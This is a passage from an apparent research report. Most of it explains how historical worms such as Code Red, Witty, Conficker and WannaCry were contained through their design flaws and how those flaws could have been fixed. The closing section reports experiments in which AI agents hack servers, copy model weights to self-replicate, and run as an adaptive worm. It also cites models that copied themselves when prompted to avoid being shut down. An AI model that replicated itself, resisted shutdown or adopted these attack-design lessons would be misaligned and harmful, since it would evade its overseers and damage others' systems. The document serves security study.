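The shutdown worked. Moore and colleagues saw no significant change in the worm's activity between August and that date, so two months of cleaning and patching had apparently done little to slow it. But the worm had eight weeks to spread before it shut down, and the original Code Red had needed only fourteen hours. By 18 September another worm, Nimda, was searching for CodeRedII's back doors, so the victims were exposed to further attack before the end date. People also released CodeRedII again. Paxson's traffic records show a version with an end date in October 2003 and another release in January 2004.

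Welchia, which Paxson calls Nachia, appeared in August 2003 as a counter-worm to Blaster. It entered computers through the same Windows flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was programmed to delete itself once the host's clock reached 2004. That rule stopped new infections and removed the worm from infected hosts, but it left Welchia more than four months to clog networks with its scanning. Paxson says most of the infections in the Blaster outbreak were really Welchia.

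Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, stopped spreading on 24 June 2012, its built-in end date. This limited how long stray copies could circulate, but security researchers had exposed the worm two years earlier, and it had already damaged the centrifuges.

### Blaster's fixed target

Blaster broke out on 11 August 2003 and was programmed to start flooding windowsupdate.com with traffic on 16 August. Microsoft withdrew the domain name. Changing the site's numeric address, as the White House had done to escape Code Red, would not have helped, because Blaster looked up its target by name.

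Microsoft could withdraw windowsupdate.com because it only redirected visitors to the address Windows itself used to fetch updates. If Blaster had targeted that second address, withdrawing it would have cut customers off from the patch they needed.

The withdrawal weakened the payload but did not affect the spread. Paxson reports that Blaster reached at least hundreds of thousands of hosts despite its flawed scanning, and he thinks a well-designed version could have infected 10 million. He also credits the outbreak with cleaning up 80% of the remaining CodeRedII infections.

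### Infection markers

CodeRedII first checked whether the machine already had a copy. If defenders know what sign a worm looks for, they can put that sign on a healthy machine, and the worm will leave that machine alone.

NotPetya, a worm disguised as ransomware, destroyed data on company networks in June 2017. It checked the Windows folder for a file with its own name minus the extension, usually perfc, and quit if the file was there. Amit Serper of the security company Cybereason found the check on the day of the outbreak, and administrators could protect a computer by creating a read-only file called perfc in that folder.

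This worked even when NotPetya spread with stolen passwords, which patching did not prevent. But each copy of the worm checked only the disk of the machine it was on, so the file had to be on each computer, whereas WannaCry's domain had to be registered only once.

In the growth equation, a marker has the same effect as a patch, but only against one worm, so administrators would have to mark most of the vulnerable hosts to stop a fast outbreak. NotPetya could spread through a company network in minutes, so most victims had no time to create the marker file on any of their machines. A copy released under another filename would also have looked for a different marker file.

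Defenders did something similar against Conficker. After cleaned machines caught the worm again, Leder and Werner (2009) offered a vaccination tool in *Know Your Enemy*. The tool imitated the flags that running copies of the worm set in a computer's memory. It kept out versions A, B and C, but it too had to run on every machine.

### Witty's damage to its own hosts

Witty, released on the evening of 19 March 2004 US time, infected computers through a flaw in ISS security products that the company had announced only the day before. Like Slammer, the worm fitted in one UDP packet and sent copies as fast as the connection allowed. It infected more than 12,000 computers in 75 minutes.

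Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, reconstructed what the Witty worm did on each machine. A copy sent 20,000 packets to random addresses, then picked one of eight possible disk numbers. If a disk with that number existed, the worm overwrote a random part of it. Either way, it then sent another 20,000 packets.

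A worm that wrecks its hosts might be expected to burn itself out. In terms of the growth equation, the damage adds to g, the rate at which infected hosts drop out. A rough calculation suggests that it added too little:

- With 12,000 vulnerable hosts, one random probe in about 358,000 finds one (2^32 divided by 12,000).
- A machine with a single disk has a one in eight chance of a write after each 20,000 packets, so it writes about once every 160,000 packets.
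- Even at the start, then, a machine damaged its disk only about twice for each new victim it found.

The damage could have ended the outbreak only if about two random disk writes were usually enough to disable a computer. Most parts of a disk are not that critical, and Paxson describes the corruption as slow. The ratio of disk writes to new infections doesn't depend on connection speed, because a faster connection increases both equally. A machine with one disk and a 10-megabit connection would have made about 33 writes in the first 75 minutes. By then the worm had infected nearly everything it could reach, and the damage mainly hurt the computers' owners.

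### The addresses Witty could not reach

Witty's random number generator worked correctly, unlike Slammer's, and produced every number from 0 to 2^32 − 1 once before repeating. The worm could have reached the whole Internet by using each number as an address. Instead, it made each address by joining the top half of one number to the top half of the next, which left some addresses out of reach. Kumar and colleagues think the worm's author misapplied standard advice that the top digits of such numbers are more random.

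The 16-number generator from the Slammer example shows the effect. With an increment of 3, it gives 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and so on through all 16 numbers. Each number has four binary digits, and the top two can be written as a value from 0 to 3. Joining these values for each pair of consecutive numbers produces only 12 of the 16 possible addresses from 00 to 33. The addresses 01, 12, 23 and 30 never occur, while 00, 11, 22 and 33 each occur twice.

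Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern at full scale. Witty could never generate 431,554,560 of the possible addresses (10.05%), and it generated exactly the same number of other addresses twice. Hosts at the addresses generated twice were infected sooner: after 1,000 seconds, Witty had infected half of the ones it would reach in the first 75 minutes, compared with about a third of the hosts at ordinary addresses.

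The paper concludes that about 10% of vulnerable hosts escaped infection, but its counts suggest that the share was somewhat lower. The worm infected 12,047 addresses that it could generate. If these were about 90% of the vulnerable population, about 1,350 other vulnerable hosts had addresses that it could not generate. However, 404 such addresses also showed up as infected. Some had probably been on a list of targets that the attacker prepared in advance, and others belonged to machines that caught the worm while monitoring traffic meant for their neighbours. If each of the 404 was a separate machine, about 7% of vulnerable hosts escaped. Some may have been second addresses of machines already counted, which would bring the figure closer to 10%.

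Either way, the error protected a small fixed group of machines and did not noticeably slow the outbreak. It was more useful to investigators, because every ordinary copy followed the same sequence and Kumar and colleagues could pick out one source that did not. That source sent packets only to addresses whose second half repeated the first, which pointed to a separate, poorly tested program for launching the worm. They identified the source as a machine at a European Internet provider from which the attacker released Witty, and gave its address to the police.

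### Conficker's daily list of domains

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. It was built to create a botnet whose controllers could send it new programs at any time. A single control server would have been easy to shut down, so the worm tried to contact its controllers through different domains every day.

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took apart the first two versions at the research institute SRI International. Version A worked as follows:

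1. It contacted one of six popular websites, such as Google or Yahoo, and read the date from the reply.
2. It turned the date into the seed for a random number generator. Every copy in the world therefore had the same seed on the same day.
3. It generated 250 names of 5 to 11 letters and gave each one of five endings, such as .com or .info.
4. It tried each name. If a server answered with a program, the worm checked the program's digital signature and ran it only if the signature was valid.
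5. It went through the list again every three hours.

Reading the date from a website let the worm avoid the wrong clocks that had affected Code Red's monthly schedule. Its authors could reach every online machine running that version by registering only one of the 250 names. But anyone who worked out the procedure could calculate the list for any future day, and several groups of researchers soon did.

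Because the worm checked signatures and only its authors held the signing key, a researcher who registered one of the names could count infected machines but could not send them a removal program. Unlike WannaCry later, the worm kept running when a domain answered. Registering a name kept the authors from using it, but defenders had to hold all 250 names every day for as long as the worm survived.

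A smaller effort of this kind had already proved hard to sustain. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domains that a spam botnet called Srizbi was going to use. FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks, and the botnet's operators regained control.

### The coalition that registered the names

The main account of the response to Conficker is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It is based on interviews with 15 members of the coalition, who also commented on the draft, so it is largely the defenders' view of their own work. Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) is a second account, written from inside ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system.

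Version B appeared at the end of December 2008 with a separate list of 250 names and three more domain endings. By January 2009, one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day, largely at its own expense. At a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February, the companies that ran the main domain endings agreed to block the names themselves. ICANN agreed to consider contract waivers and later waived its fees for these names. China's registry agreed to help soon after a public holiday, though the group had expected its help to be hard to get. When Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February, its members held every Conficker name for the next ten days.

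They also had to deal with names that already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that the worm would contact on 13 March, and millions of infected computers could have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes.

### The authors' answer

Conficker's developers had already fixed one weakness in version A, which relied on an outside website to download a file that matched Internet addresses to countries. When the file was moved, the worm became less able to spread, so version B carried its own copy.

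They responded to the coalition just as quickly. Four days after the announcement, researchers found a modified version B that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Version C, a much larger rewrite, began replacing older copies in early March. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) estimates that version C left as little as 15% of version B's code unchanged, and suggests that version C's new domain list was a direct response to the blocking.

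| Version | Names generated each day | Top-level domains (such as .com) | Names each machine tried | Machines that one missed name could reach that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 5 | 250 | All running A and online |
| B | 250 | 8 | 250 | All running B and online |
| C, from 1 April 2009 | 50,000 | 110 | 500 | About 1% of those running C |

The last column follows from the number of names each machine tried. A machine with version C picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random, so it had about a 1% chance of trying any particular one. To reach half of these machines in a day, the worm's authors would have needed about 70 names that the coalition had missed. The longer list therefore made the defenders' work 200 times larger, but each name they missed let the worm's authors reach only about a hundredth as many machines.

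This may be why some members of the coalition thought the list was a distraction. They saw more danger in another new feature, a peer-to-peer network that let machines with version C find one another and pass on signed programs directly, without using any domain. SRI International noted in a later analysis that defenders had no comparable way to obstruct this network.

The worm's authors got version C onto already infected machines partly because of the defenders' errors. The Rendon Group says that the coalition failed to register two domain names in March, on the 10th and the 17th, though elsewhere it gives the number as three. Nearly a million computers moved to version C despite the blocking, each after contacting a domain from the older, shorter lists. The worm's authors needed only one unregistered domain from those lists to deliver the update.

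Version C still contained a fixed date, 1 April, before which it would not use the new list. Researchers could read this date in the code, which gave the coalition about three weeks to prepare. ICANN contacted more than a hundred national registries, though it had trouble reaching some of them. Most cooperated, but Piscitello reports that certain registries refused to block names without a court order. Nothing happened on 1 April, and the Rendon Group states that the coalition blocked all the names that day. That is hard to reconcile with the refusals, although a few gaps would have mattered little because the worm chose 500 names at random.

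A week later, the authors used the peer-to-peer network to send out version E, which installed a spam-sending program and a fake antivirus product that prompted users to pay. Version E removed itself on 3 May and left version C in place.

### What the coalition still achieved

The blocking worked much better against versions A and B than against C. The Rendon Group knew of no further update that reached the older versions after the errors in March, and those versions made up most of the botnet. In April, the worm's authors sent their spam program and fake antivirus product to machines that had the peer-to-peer network, while machines that still depended on the old domain lists received nothing. This rough comparison suggests that the coalition kept several million computers out of the authors' reach. The authors had shown in the preceding months that they could rewrite almost anything in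 the worm, but they needed an open channel to deliver new code to machines that already ran the old code.

All but one interviewee called the effort at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. It is less certain that an attack would have happened without it. The Rendon Group observes that the worm's author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been deterred by the publicity. Interviewees also thought that a determined author would eventually have found another gap in the domain registrations.

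The coalition did little to get infected computers cleaned, and members described their attempts in terms such as "absolute failure". In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some for a second time. A year after the outbreak began, versions A and B remained on between 5 and 13 million computers. The range is wide because it is hard to count machines from Internet addresses.

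The domain blocking achieved one of the four outcomes used here to judge how a worm was stopped. It limited the payload, but this took constant work. Piscitello calls the containment temporary and says that blocking lists of names does not scale. Some national registries later stopped blocking version C's names, while the registries needed to block names for versions A and B continued. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that six years after defenders took over the domains, the attackers had abandoned Conficker, but nearly a million machines were still infected.

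## How much past containment depended on worms that could not adapt

Worms' fixed logic helped defenders in nearly every outbreak described so far, but it seldom kept a worm from reaching most of the hosts it could infect. The table compares each worm's main flaw, or the feature defenders could exploit, with four outcomes: ending new infections, limiting the payload, cleaning infected hosts and reducing the number of vulnerable hosts.

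| Worm | Flaw or lever | Outcome it served | Before or after the worm had infected most vulnerable hosts | What else ended or limited the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Failing check for other copies | None, but the overload exposed the worm | Unclear | Renamed compilers, repaired programs, disconnection |
| Code Red version 1, 2001 | Same address lists on every host | Slowed new infections | Before | Version 2 overtook it within a week |
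| Code Red version 2, 2001 | Calendar and fixed target address | Paused new infections and limited the payload | After | Patching and filters, which did not prevent its return |
| CodeRedII, 2001 | End date | Ended new infections | After | Little, until the end date |
| Slammer, 2003 | Memory-only | Cleaned hosts, usually for minutes | After | Filters and patching |
| Blaster, 2003 | Fixed target name | Limited the payload | Probably after | Welchia, which deleted it and tried to patch its hosts |
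| Welchia, 2003 | Self-removal in 2004 | Ended new infections and cleaned hosts | Probably after | Unclear |
| Witty, 2004 | Addresses it could not generate | Kept 7 to 10% of the vulnerable pool out of reach | Before | It ran out of hosts |
| Conficker, 2008 | Predictable domains | Limited the payload | Unclear, about three months into the outbreak | Slow patching and cleaning |
| Stuxnet, exposed 2010 | End date in 2012 | Ended new infections | Unclear | Its exposure two years earlier |
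| WannaCry, 2017 | Domain check | Ended most new infections and limited the payload | Probably before | Patching and firewalls |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Marker file | Reduced the vulnerable pool, one host at a time | After, for most victims | Unclear |

Only two of these flaws, the shared address lists in Code Red's first version and WannaCry's domain check, greatly reduced the number of hosts that a worm took over. The WannaCry entry is marked "probably" because it relies on Kryptos Logic's estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the domain's registration and entered 2 to 3 million harmlessly afterwards. Neither flaw lasted, as someone corrected the lists within a week and an altered WannaCry with a new domain appeared after about 36 hours.

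### Four things these worms could not do

It is tempting to say that the worms failed because they could not reason, but that phrase covers four separate inabilities:

- **Noticing:** detecting that something is wrong, such as an attack that has no effect.
- **Revising:** changing its own code after release.
- **Coordinating:** sharing information or dividing work with other copies.
- **Judging:** working out whether an action in the code serves the goal.

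Every flaw depended on the worm's inability to revise itself, because even a copy that detected a problem could not have corrected it. The next table lists the other inabilities behind each flaw, and whether the worm's author could have removed the flaw by ordinary testing before release or by sending new code to running copies.

| Flaw | Inabilities besides revising | Would ordinary testing have shown it? | Could a remote update have removed it? |
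|---|---|---|---|
| Morris: failing check for other copies | Noticing, coordinating | Yes, on a few machines | Yes, before the machines became overloaded |
| Morris: blocked by a directory named sh | Noticing | Only if a tester thought of it | Yes |
| Code Red version 1: shared address lists | Noticing, coordinating | Yes, on two machines | Yes |
| Code Red and Blaster: fixed targets | Judging | No, defenders moved or withdrew the targets later | Yes |
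| Code Red: calendar | Judging | Yes, by changing the clock | Only before the copies went dormant |
| Slammer: memory-only | None | Yes, with one restart | Yes, by adding code to save the worm to disk |
| Slammer and Witty: errors in choosing addresses | Noticing | Yes, by logging the addresses | Yes |
| Witty: damage to its own hosts | Judging | Yes | Yes |
| Conficker: predictable domains | Noticing, coordinating | No, they worked as designed | Yes, as version C showed |
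| WannaCry and NotPetya: conditions for quitting | Judging | Yes, by setting up the domain or file | Only in copies already running |
| CodeRedII, Welchia and Stuxnet: end dates | Judging | They worked as written | Yes, before the date |

The entries for judging depend on what each worm's author wanted, which is often unknown. An end date is a flaw only if the author wanted the worm to keep going. Witty's author presumably meant to damage disks, even if that somewhat limited the worm's spread.

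A worm can detect an obstacle without reasoning, and fixed logic can handle any obstacle that the worm's author foresees. Code Red flooded its target with traffic only if a server answered at the target address, so its copies could detect that the White House's old address was dead. They had no rule for what to do next, but the author could have written one, such as looking up the site's new address by name.

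Copies of a worm can also coordinate by following a fixed rule. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that starts with a list of 10,000 to 50,000 machines that might be vulnerable. Each time it infects one, it gives the new copy half of the remaining list and keeps the other half. The copies never search the same part of the list, so they avoid the duplication that slowed Code Red's first version. The list can be inaccurate, because the worm would get through it in seconds even if only 10 to 20% of the machines were vulnerable.

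Judgement is harder to replace with a rule. WannaCry could detect that its domain had answered, but not whether it was in a sandbox or on a real computer after someone had registered the domain. The Necurs trojan reduced this ambiguity by looking up five random domains instead of one. With that rule, WannaCry would have kept spreading after Hutchins registered its domain, although defenders might then have found another way to stop it. A malware author can keep adding rules, but each covers only situations the author has imagined.

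### What a more careful author could have fixed

Ordinary testing would have exposed many of the flaws, including the shared address lists in Code Red's first version. Spafford reports that the Morris worm was supposed to send a one-byte message to a computer at Berkeley after about one infection in fifteen, possibly so that its author could track its progress. A bug kept it from ever sending the message, and a single test run with a network monitor would have shown this.

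A worm's author cannot easily test it at full scale without releasing it. The Morris worm's failures grew worse under heavy load, so a test on two idle machines might have missed them. Its first known run, at Cornell, may have been a final test.

Remote updates would have fixed most of the flaws that testing missed, including Code Red's fixed target. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that attackers could update a released worm with cryptographically protected messages, and Conficker later used such updates. An update only works on a copy that is running and can receive it. WannaCry's author could not update a copy that quit at startup, but a running copy could receive new code and spread without the check that made other copies quit.

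The flaws are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than they first appear. Most show what happened when an author released a poorly tested worm and then could not change it or did not try. Conficker's developers kept updating it, and defenders had a much harder time containing it.

### How quickly owners patched

Patching does not depend on any flaw in a worm. Moore and colleagues at CAIDA measured patching for Code Red. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, they picked 10,000 addresses at random from the 359,000 infected on 19 July and probed each one to see whether its web server was still vulnerable.

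After the worm returned in August, the share of surveyed servers that owners had patched reached 64%, but it varied widely between countries. By 14 August it was 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with countries where English is not the main language. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany had reached 56% and English-speaking Australia only 37%. Addresses ending in .edu, which mostly belong to American universities, had the highest share, 81%.

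The survey could only classify servers that answered. Some Internet providers had blocked web traffic in both directions, some owners had turned the server off, and some addresses had passed to other computers. At home.com, the provider with the most identifiable victims, 44% of probes found an unpatched server, 5% found a patched one, and 38% failed to connect. A host behind a provider's block was safe from outside probes while the block lasted, but it might still have been vulnerable.

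Even patching 64% of vulnerable hosts would not have ended the outbreak. With 36% still vulnerable, each infected host would have infected about 0.6 others an hour, instead of the July rate of about 1.6, and the worm would still have doubled in little more than an hour. If owners took a day on average to clean an infected host, they would have had to patch about 97% of vulnerable hosts for the worm to die out.

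### How quickly filters would have had to act

Filters can work faster than patching because they do not require anyone to repair the vulnerable computers. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues asked how fast an automatic system would have to react to contain a worm like Code Red without using any flaw in it. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable hosts, with each infected host sending 10 probes a second, and compared two methods:

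- **Address blocking:** a fixed time after a host becomes infected, every other host starts ignoring its traffic.
- **Content filtering:** a fixed time after the first infection, every host starts rejecting packets that contain a signature, a piece of data that identifies the worm.

Address blocking had to react within 20 minutes, and content filtering within two hours, to keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable hosts for 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

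The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's probe rate. About one probe in 12,000 finds a vulnerable host, so an infected host sending 10 probes a second takes about 20 minutes to find one. If the system blocks infected hosts sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because one signature stops every copy, including those on unidentified hosts. The filtering only has to start before the outbreak as a whole grows too large.

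Faster worms leave defenders much less time to react. At 100 probes a second, address blocking had to start within three minutes and content filtering within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%. (The paper elsewhere gives 18 minutes for a 1% limit, but the growth equation fits 10% better.) At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within two minutes. Each copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second early on. Doubling every 8.5 seconds, the worm would have grown from one host to a tenth of its 75,000 victims in less than two minutes.

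These times assume that every host takes part and receives the information at once. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage, using a map of Internet connections from the day of the Code Red outbreak:

- With a two-hour reaction time and filters at the borders of three quarters of customer networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts.
- With the same reaction time and filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers, it reached less than 5%, because those providers carry most of the traffic between other networks.
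- When the worm sent 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep it below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They missed only 0.3% of the paths between networks, but the worm could spread through those.

No such system existed in 2001, so administrators set up filters by hand. The campus filter that cut off CAIDA's main monitor went up six and a half hours after version 2 appeared. In the simulation, the time limit was two hours, assuming every network took part.

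Content filtering also depends on every copy of a worm looking alike, although this is not a flaw in the usual sense. If each copy had a different form, each would need its own signature, and Moore and colleagues note that filtering would work no better than address blocking. Defenders would have 20 minutes to respond to a worm like Code Red, instead of two hours. A worm could change its form by following a fixed rule, so this defence could fail even against a worm that cannot reason.

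### Whether defenders were lucky

Moore and Shannon wrote that the Internet had "dodged a bullet" with Code Red and that its stability depended too much on luck. They cited the worm's flaws, including its cutoff date and fixed target, and noted that it did no significant damage to the machines it infected, though it could have corrupted their data or erased their disks. Spafford similarly wrote that the Morris worm's lack of damage "could have been an accident". Moore and colleagues judged in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer would probably have been far worse with a malicious payload or a more popular target.

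The amount of damage the payloads did depended a great deal on luck. Code Red had already broken into its hosts and could have erased their disks despite the flaws in its calendar and target address, but its author had not written code to do that. Witty and NotPetya later did destroy data on their hosts' disks.

Luck is a weaker explanation for why the worms stopped spreading, because most of the flaws took effect after a worm had infected most of the machines vulnerable to it, too late to prevent many infections. Defenders do not necessarily deserve the credit either. Slammer stopped gaining hosts mainly because few vulnerable ones remained.

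After the first wave, containment depended more on defenders. Spafford reports that participants at a review meeting days after the Morris worm credited its quick end almost entirely to informal contacts among Unix specialists. These specialists could exchange source code and fixes because the Internet of 1988 was open and many of its administrators were experts. The overload the worm caused helped alert them, but they still had to repair sendmail and finger. Owners and providers did similar work against Code Red, although the survey shows that patching was slow and uneven.

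Some outbreaks also stayed small because only a limited number of machines were vulnerable. Spafford thinks the Morris worm reached at most 10% of the machines on the Internet because they ran many different operating systems. Having few vulnerable machines used to give some protection, because a scanning worm took a long time to find them. Slammer's speed removed much of that protection. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 vulnerable hosts in under an hour, and a year after Slammer, Witty infected 12,000 in 75 minutes.

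The pool of vulnerable machines also depends on which attacks a worm carries. The Morris worm's finger attack worked on VAX computers but only crashed the finger service on Suns. Spafford thinks the worm's author could have written a working version for Suns in a few hours. Nimda, released in 2001, had at least five ways of spreading, including email. Staniford and colleagues explain that many firewalls let its emails through and left mail servers to remove malicious messages. Those servers relied on signatures, so they were little use in the first minutes to hours of the outbreak. A worm could not add to the attacks it was written with, which partly limited the number of machines it could infect.

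### The worms missing from the histories

The best-known worms are a poor sample of all worms. People noticed the Morris worm and Slammer because both caused overloads. Moore and colleagues observe that if Slammer had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify it. Defenders might never have found many of the infected machines. Slammer would have missed few victims by stopping then, because it had already infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts.

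Staniford and colleagues argued that a worm that spread slowly and hid in normal traffic could take control of 10 million hosts. If any such worm was never detected, nobody could have studied it.

Even a noisy worm could spread partly undetected. CAIDA's monitors detected Code Red through its random probes of the public Internet, but 390 of the infected addresses belonged to a range reserved for private networks. Moore and colleagues took this as a sign that the worm had infected many more machines inside private networks, where the monitors could not detect them.

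Worms that defenders stopped early are missing from the record too. Zou and colleagues say that human countermeasures stop most new viruses and worms before they infect many computers, but give no figures. Counting these worms would make past defences look better and counting undetected ones would make them look worse, but nobody knows which group is larger.

This selection also weakens the finding that flaws usually acted late. Worms become famous by spreading widely, so histories tend to leave out worms that a flaw stopped in the first hour. Code Red's first version might be almost forgotten if the second had not followed. Flaws that act early may therefore be much more common than the comparison of famous worms suggests.

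### What would have happened without the flaws

Code Red gives the most reliable estimate of how much a flaw mattered, because its two versions were nearly the same except that version 2 corrected the flawed random seed, and version 2 spread roughly 300 times as fast. Without the flaw, version 1 would almost certainly have caused a large outbreak a week before version 2 did.

Witty's outbreak supports a smaller claim, that a correct address generator would probably have let the worm infect most of the hosts at addresses it could not generate. An arithmetic error excluded those addresses, and the error had nothing to do with which owners had patched, so the hosts there serve as a comparison group.

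WannaCry's domain check prevented a great deal of encryption, because the program encrypted files when it could not reach the domain. But the sinkhole's records cannot show how many computers the check protected.

Code Red's spread without its midnight cutoff is harder to estimate, because Staniford et al. and Zou et al. disagree about how many vulnerable servers it had left to infect. Even if about 40% were still uninfected, as Zou et al.'s estimate implies, many of them might have escaped infection without the cutoff, because defenders and congestion were already slowing the worm.

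If the Morris worm had correctly checked for other copies of itself, it would have crashed fewer machines, but it would probably have had more time to spread before people noticed and responded.

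## What AI agents have shown they can do when a plan is blocked

The worms described so far kept their flaws until a person changed the code. An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can change its approach while it runs. Most measurements of how well agents do this date from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all come from test networks that nobody was defending.

### Degrees of adaptation

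An adaptive agent changes its plan when a step fails. Three simpler kinds of program can look similar to an observer, but they would respond differently to an obstacle such as the directory named sh that blocked the Morris worm.

| Kind of program | What happens when the directory blocks it |
|---|---|
| Fixed script, such as the Morris worm | It repeats the failed step on every machine protected this way |
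| Script that its authors update remotely, such as Conficker | It fails until an author notices and sends new code |
| Program that asks a language model for single steps | It sends the error to the model and runs the reply, but keeps no record of failures and may repeat them |
| Adaptive agent | It records the failure, looks for other ways to reach its goal, and may move on to another machine |

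Real systems often fall between these categories, because an agent combines a model with a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model information and carries out its commands. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks. The model tended to persist with attacks that could not work, so the harness counted failures and used a fixed rule to determine when the model had to choose a different attack.

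### Long attacks on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack rather than a single step. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

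A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, although the earlier version had never finished it.

A program that can't recover from a failed step needs a very high success rate at each step to complete a long attack. To complete a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, it would need a success rate of about 96% at every step, and to complete it in 6 of 10, about 98%. An agent that can try again after a failure can finish with a lower success rate at each step.

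AISI made recovery easier than it would be on a real network. It gave the models initial access to networks with no active defenders, and it did not penalize actions that would trigger alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder test network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. According to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile*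 (2026), AISI said this ability to adapt played a notable part in the models' success.

This is the best evidence so far that an agent can notice an obstacle its designers did not plan for and change its approach. But the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

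### What self-replication requires

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. An agent that runs its own language model must also copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and find a computer powerful enough to run the model. The weights of one model in the experiments below take up about 119 gigabytes.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and staying there for long periods. They found that leading models succeeded at many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models were weakest at installing copies on new computers and keeping access to them. AISI cautioned that a model that passed every component test might still be unable to replicate itself.

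*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could carry out the whole process of self-replication by breaking into a server, copying a model and its harness there, and getting the copy to answer requests. The table gives some of the results, excluding runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
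|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 |

The Claude models did not have access to their own weights and copied those of a Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, copied itself. Most of the Claude models' failures came after the break-in, during the long process of moving and starting the model. Success at this stage rose sharply within a year, so older results are a poor guide to the limits of newer models.

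Leaving out refusals makes some models look more capable than they were in practice. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of the 36 runs it did not refuse (33%), but it refused another 46, so its success rate over all 82 runs was 15%.

Air and colleagues also ran a chain across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine through a different weakness. If each copying attempt had the one-in-three success rate in the table, all three would succeed about once in 27 runs. The chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable.

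The researchers had done some of the agent's work in advance. The prompt named the target, and each target had one easy weakness, no defences, and processors suitable for running the model. The application on each target also stored the login details that the agent needed. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

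These experiments measure whether an agent can copy itself when told to, and provide little evidence about whether it would try unprompted. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found no spontaneous attempts while measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

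### A worm that plans its own attacks

Guan and colleagues ran a test closer to a traditional outbreak. In each of 15 trials, they released their worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 hosts and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 hosts and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper says that it took control of 73.8% of the network, but that seems to be the share of identified weaknesses it exploited. The share of hosts is 70%.)

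Earlier worms were limited to the attacks they were written with, but this one could use information published after its model was trained. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three hosts with weaknesses disclosed in April and May 2026. Its harness supplied public descriptions of these weaknesses, in some cases with instructions for exploiting them, so the worm did not discover them itself.

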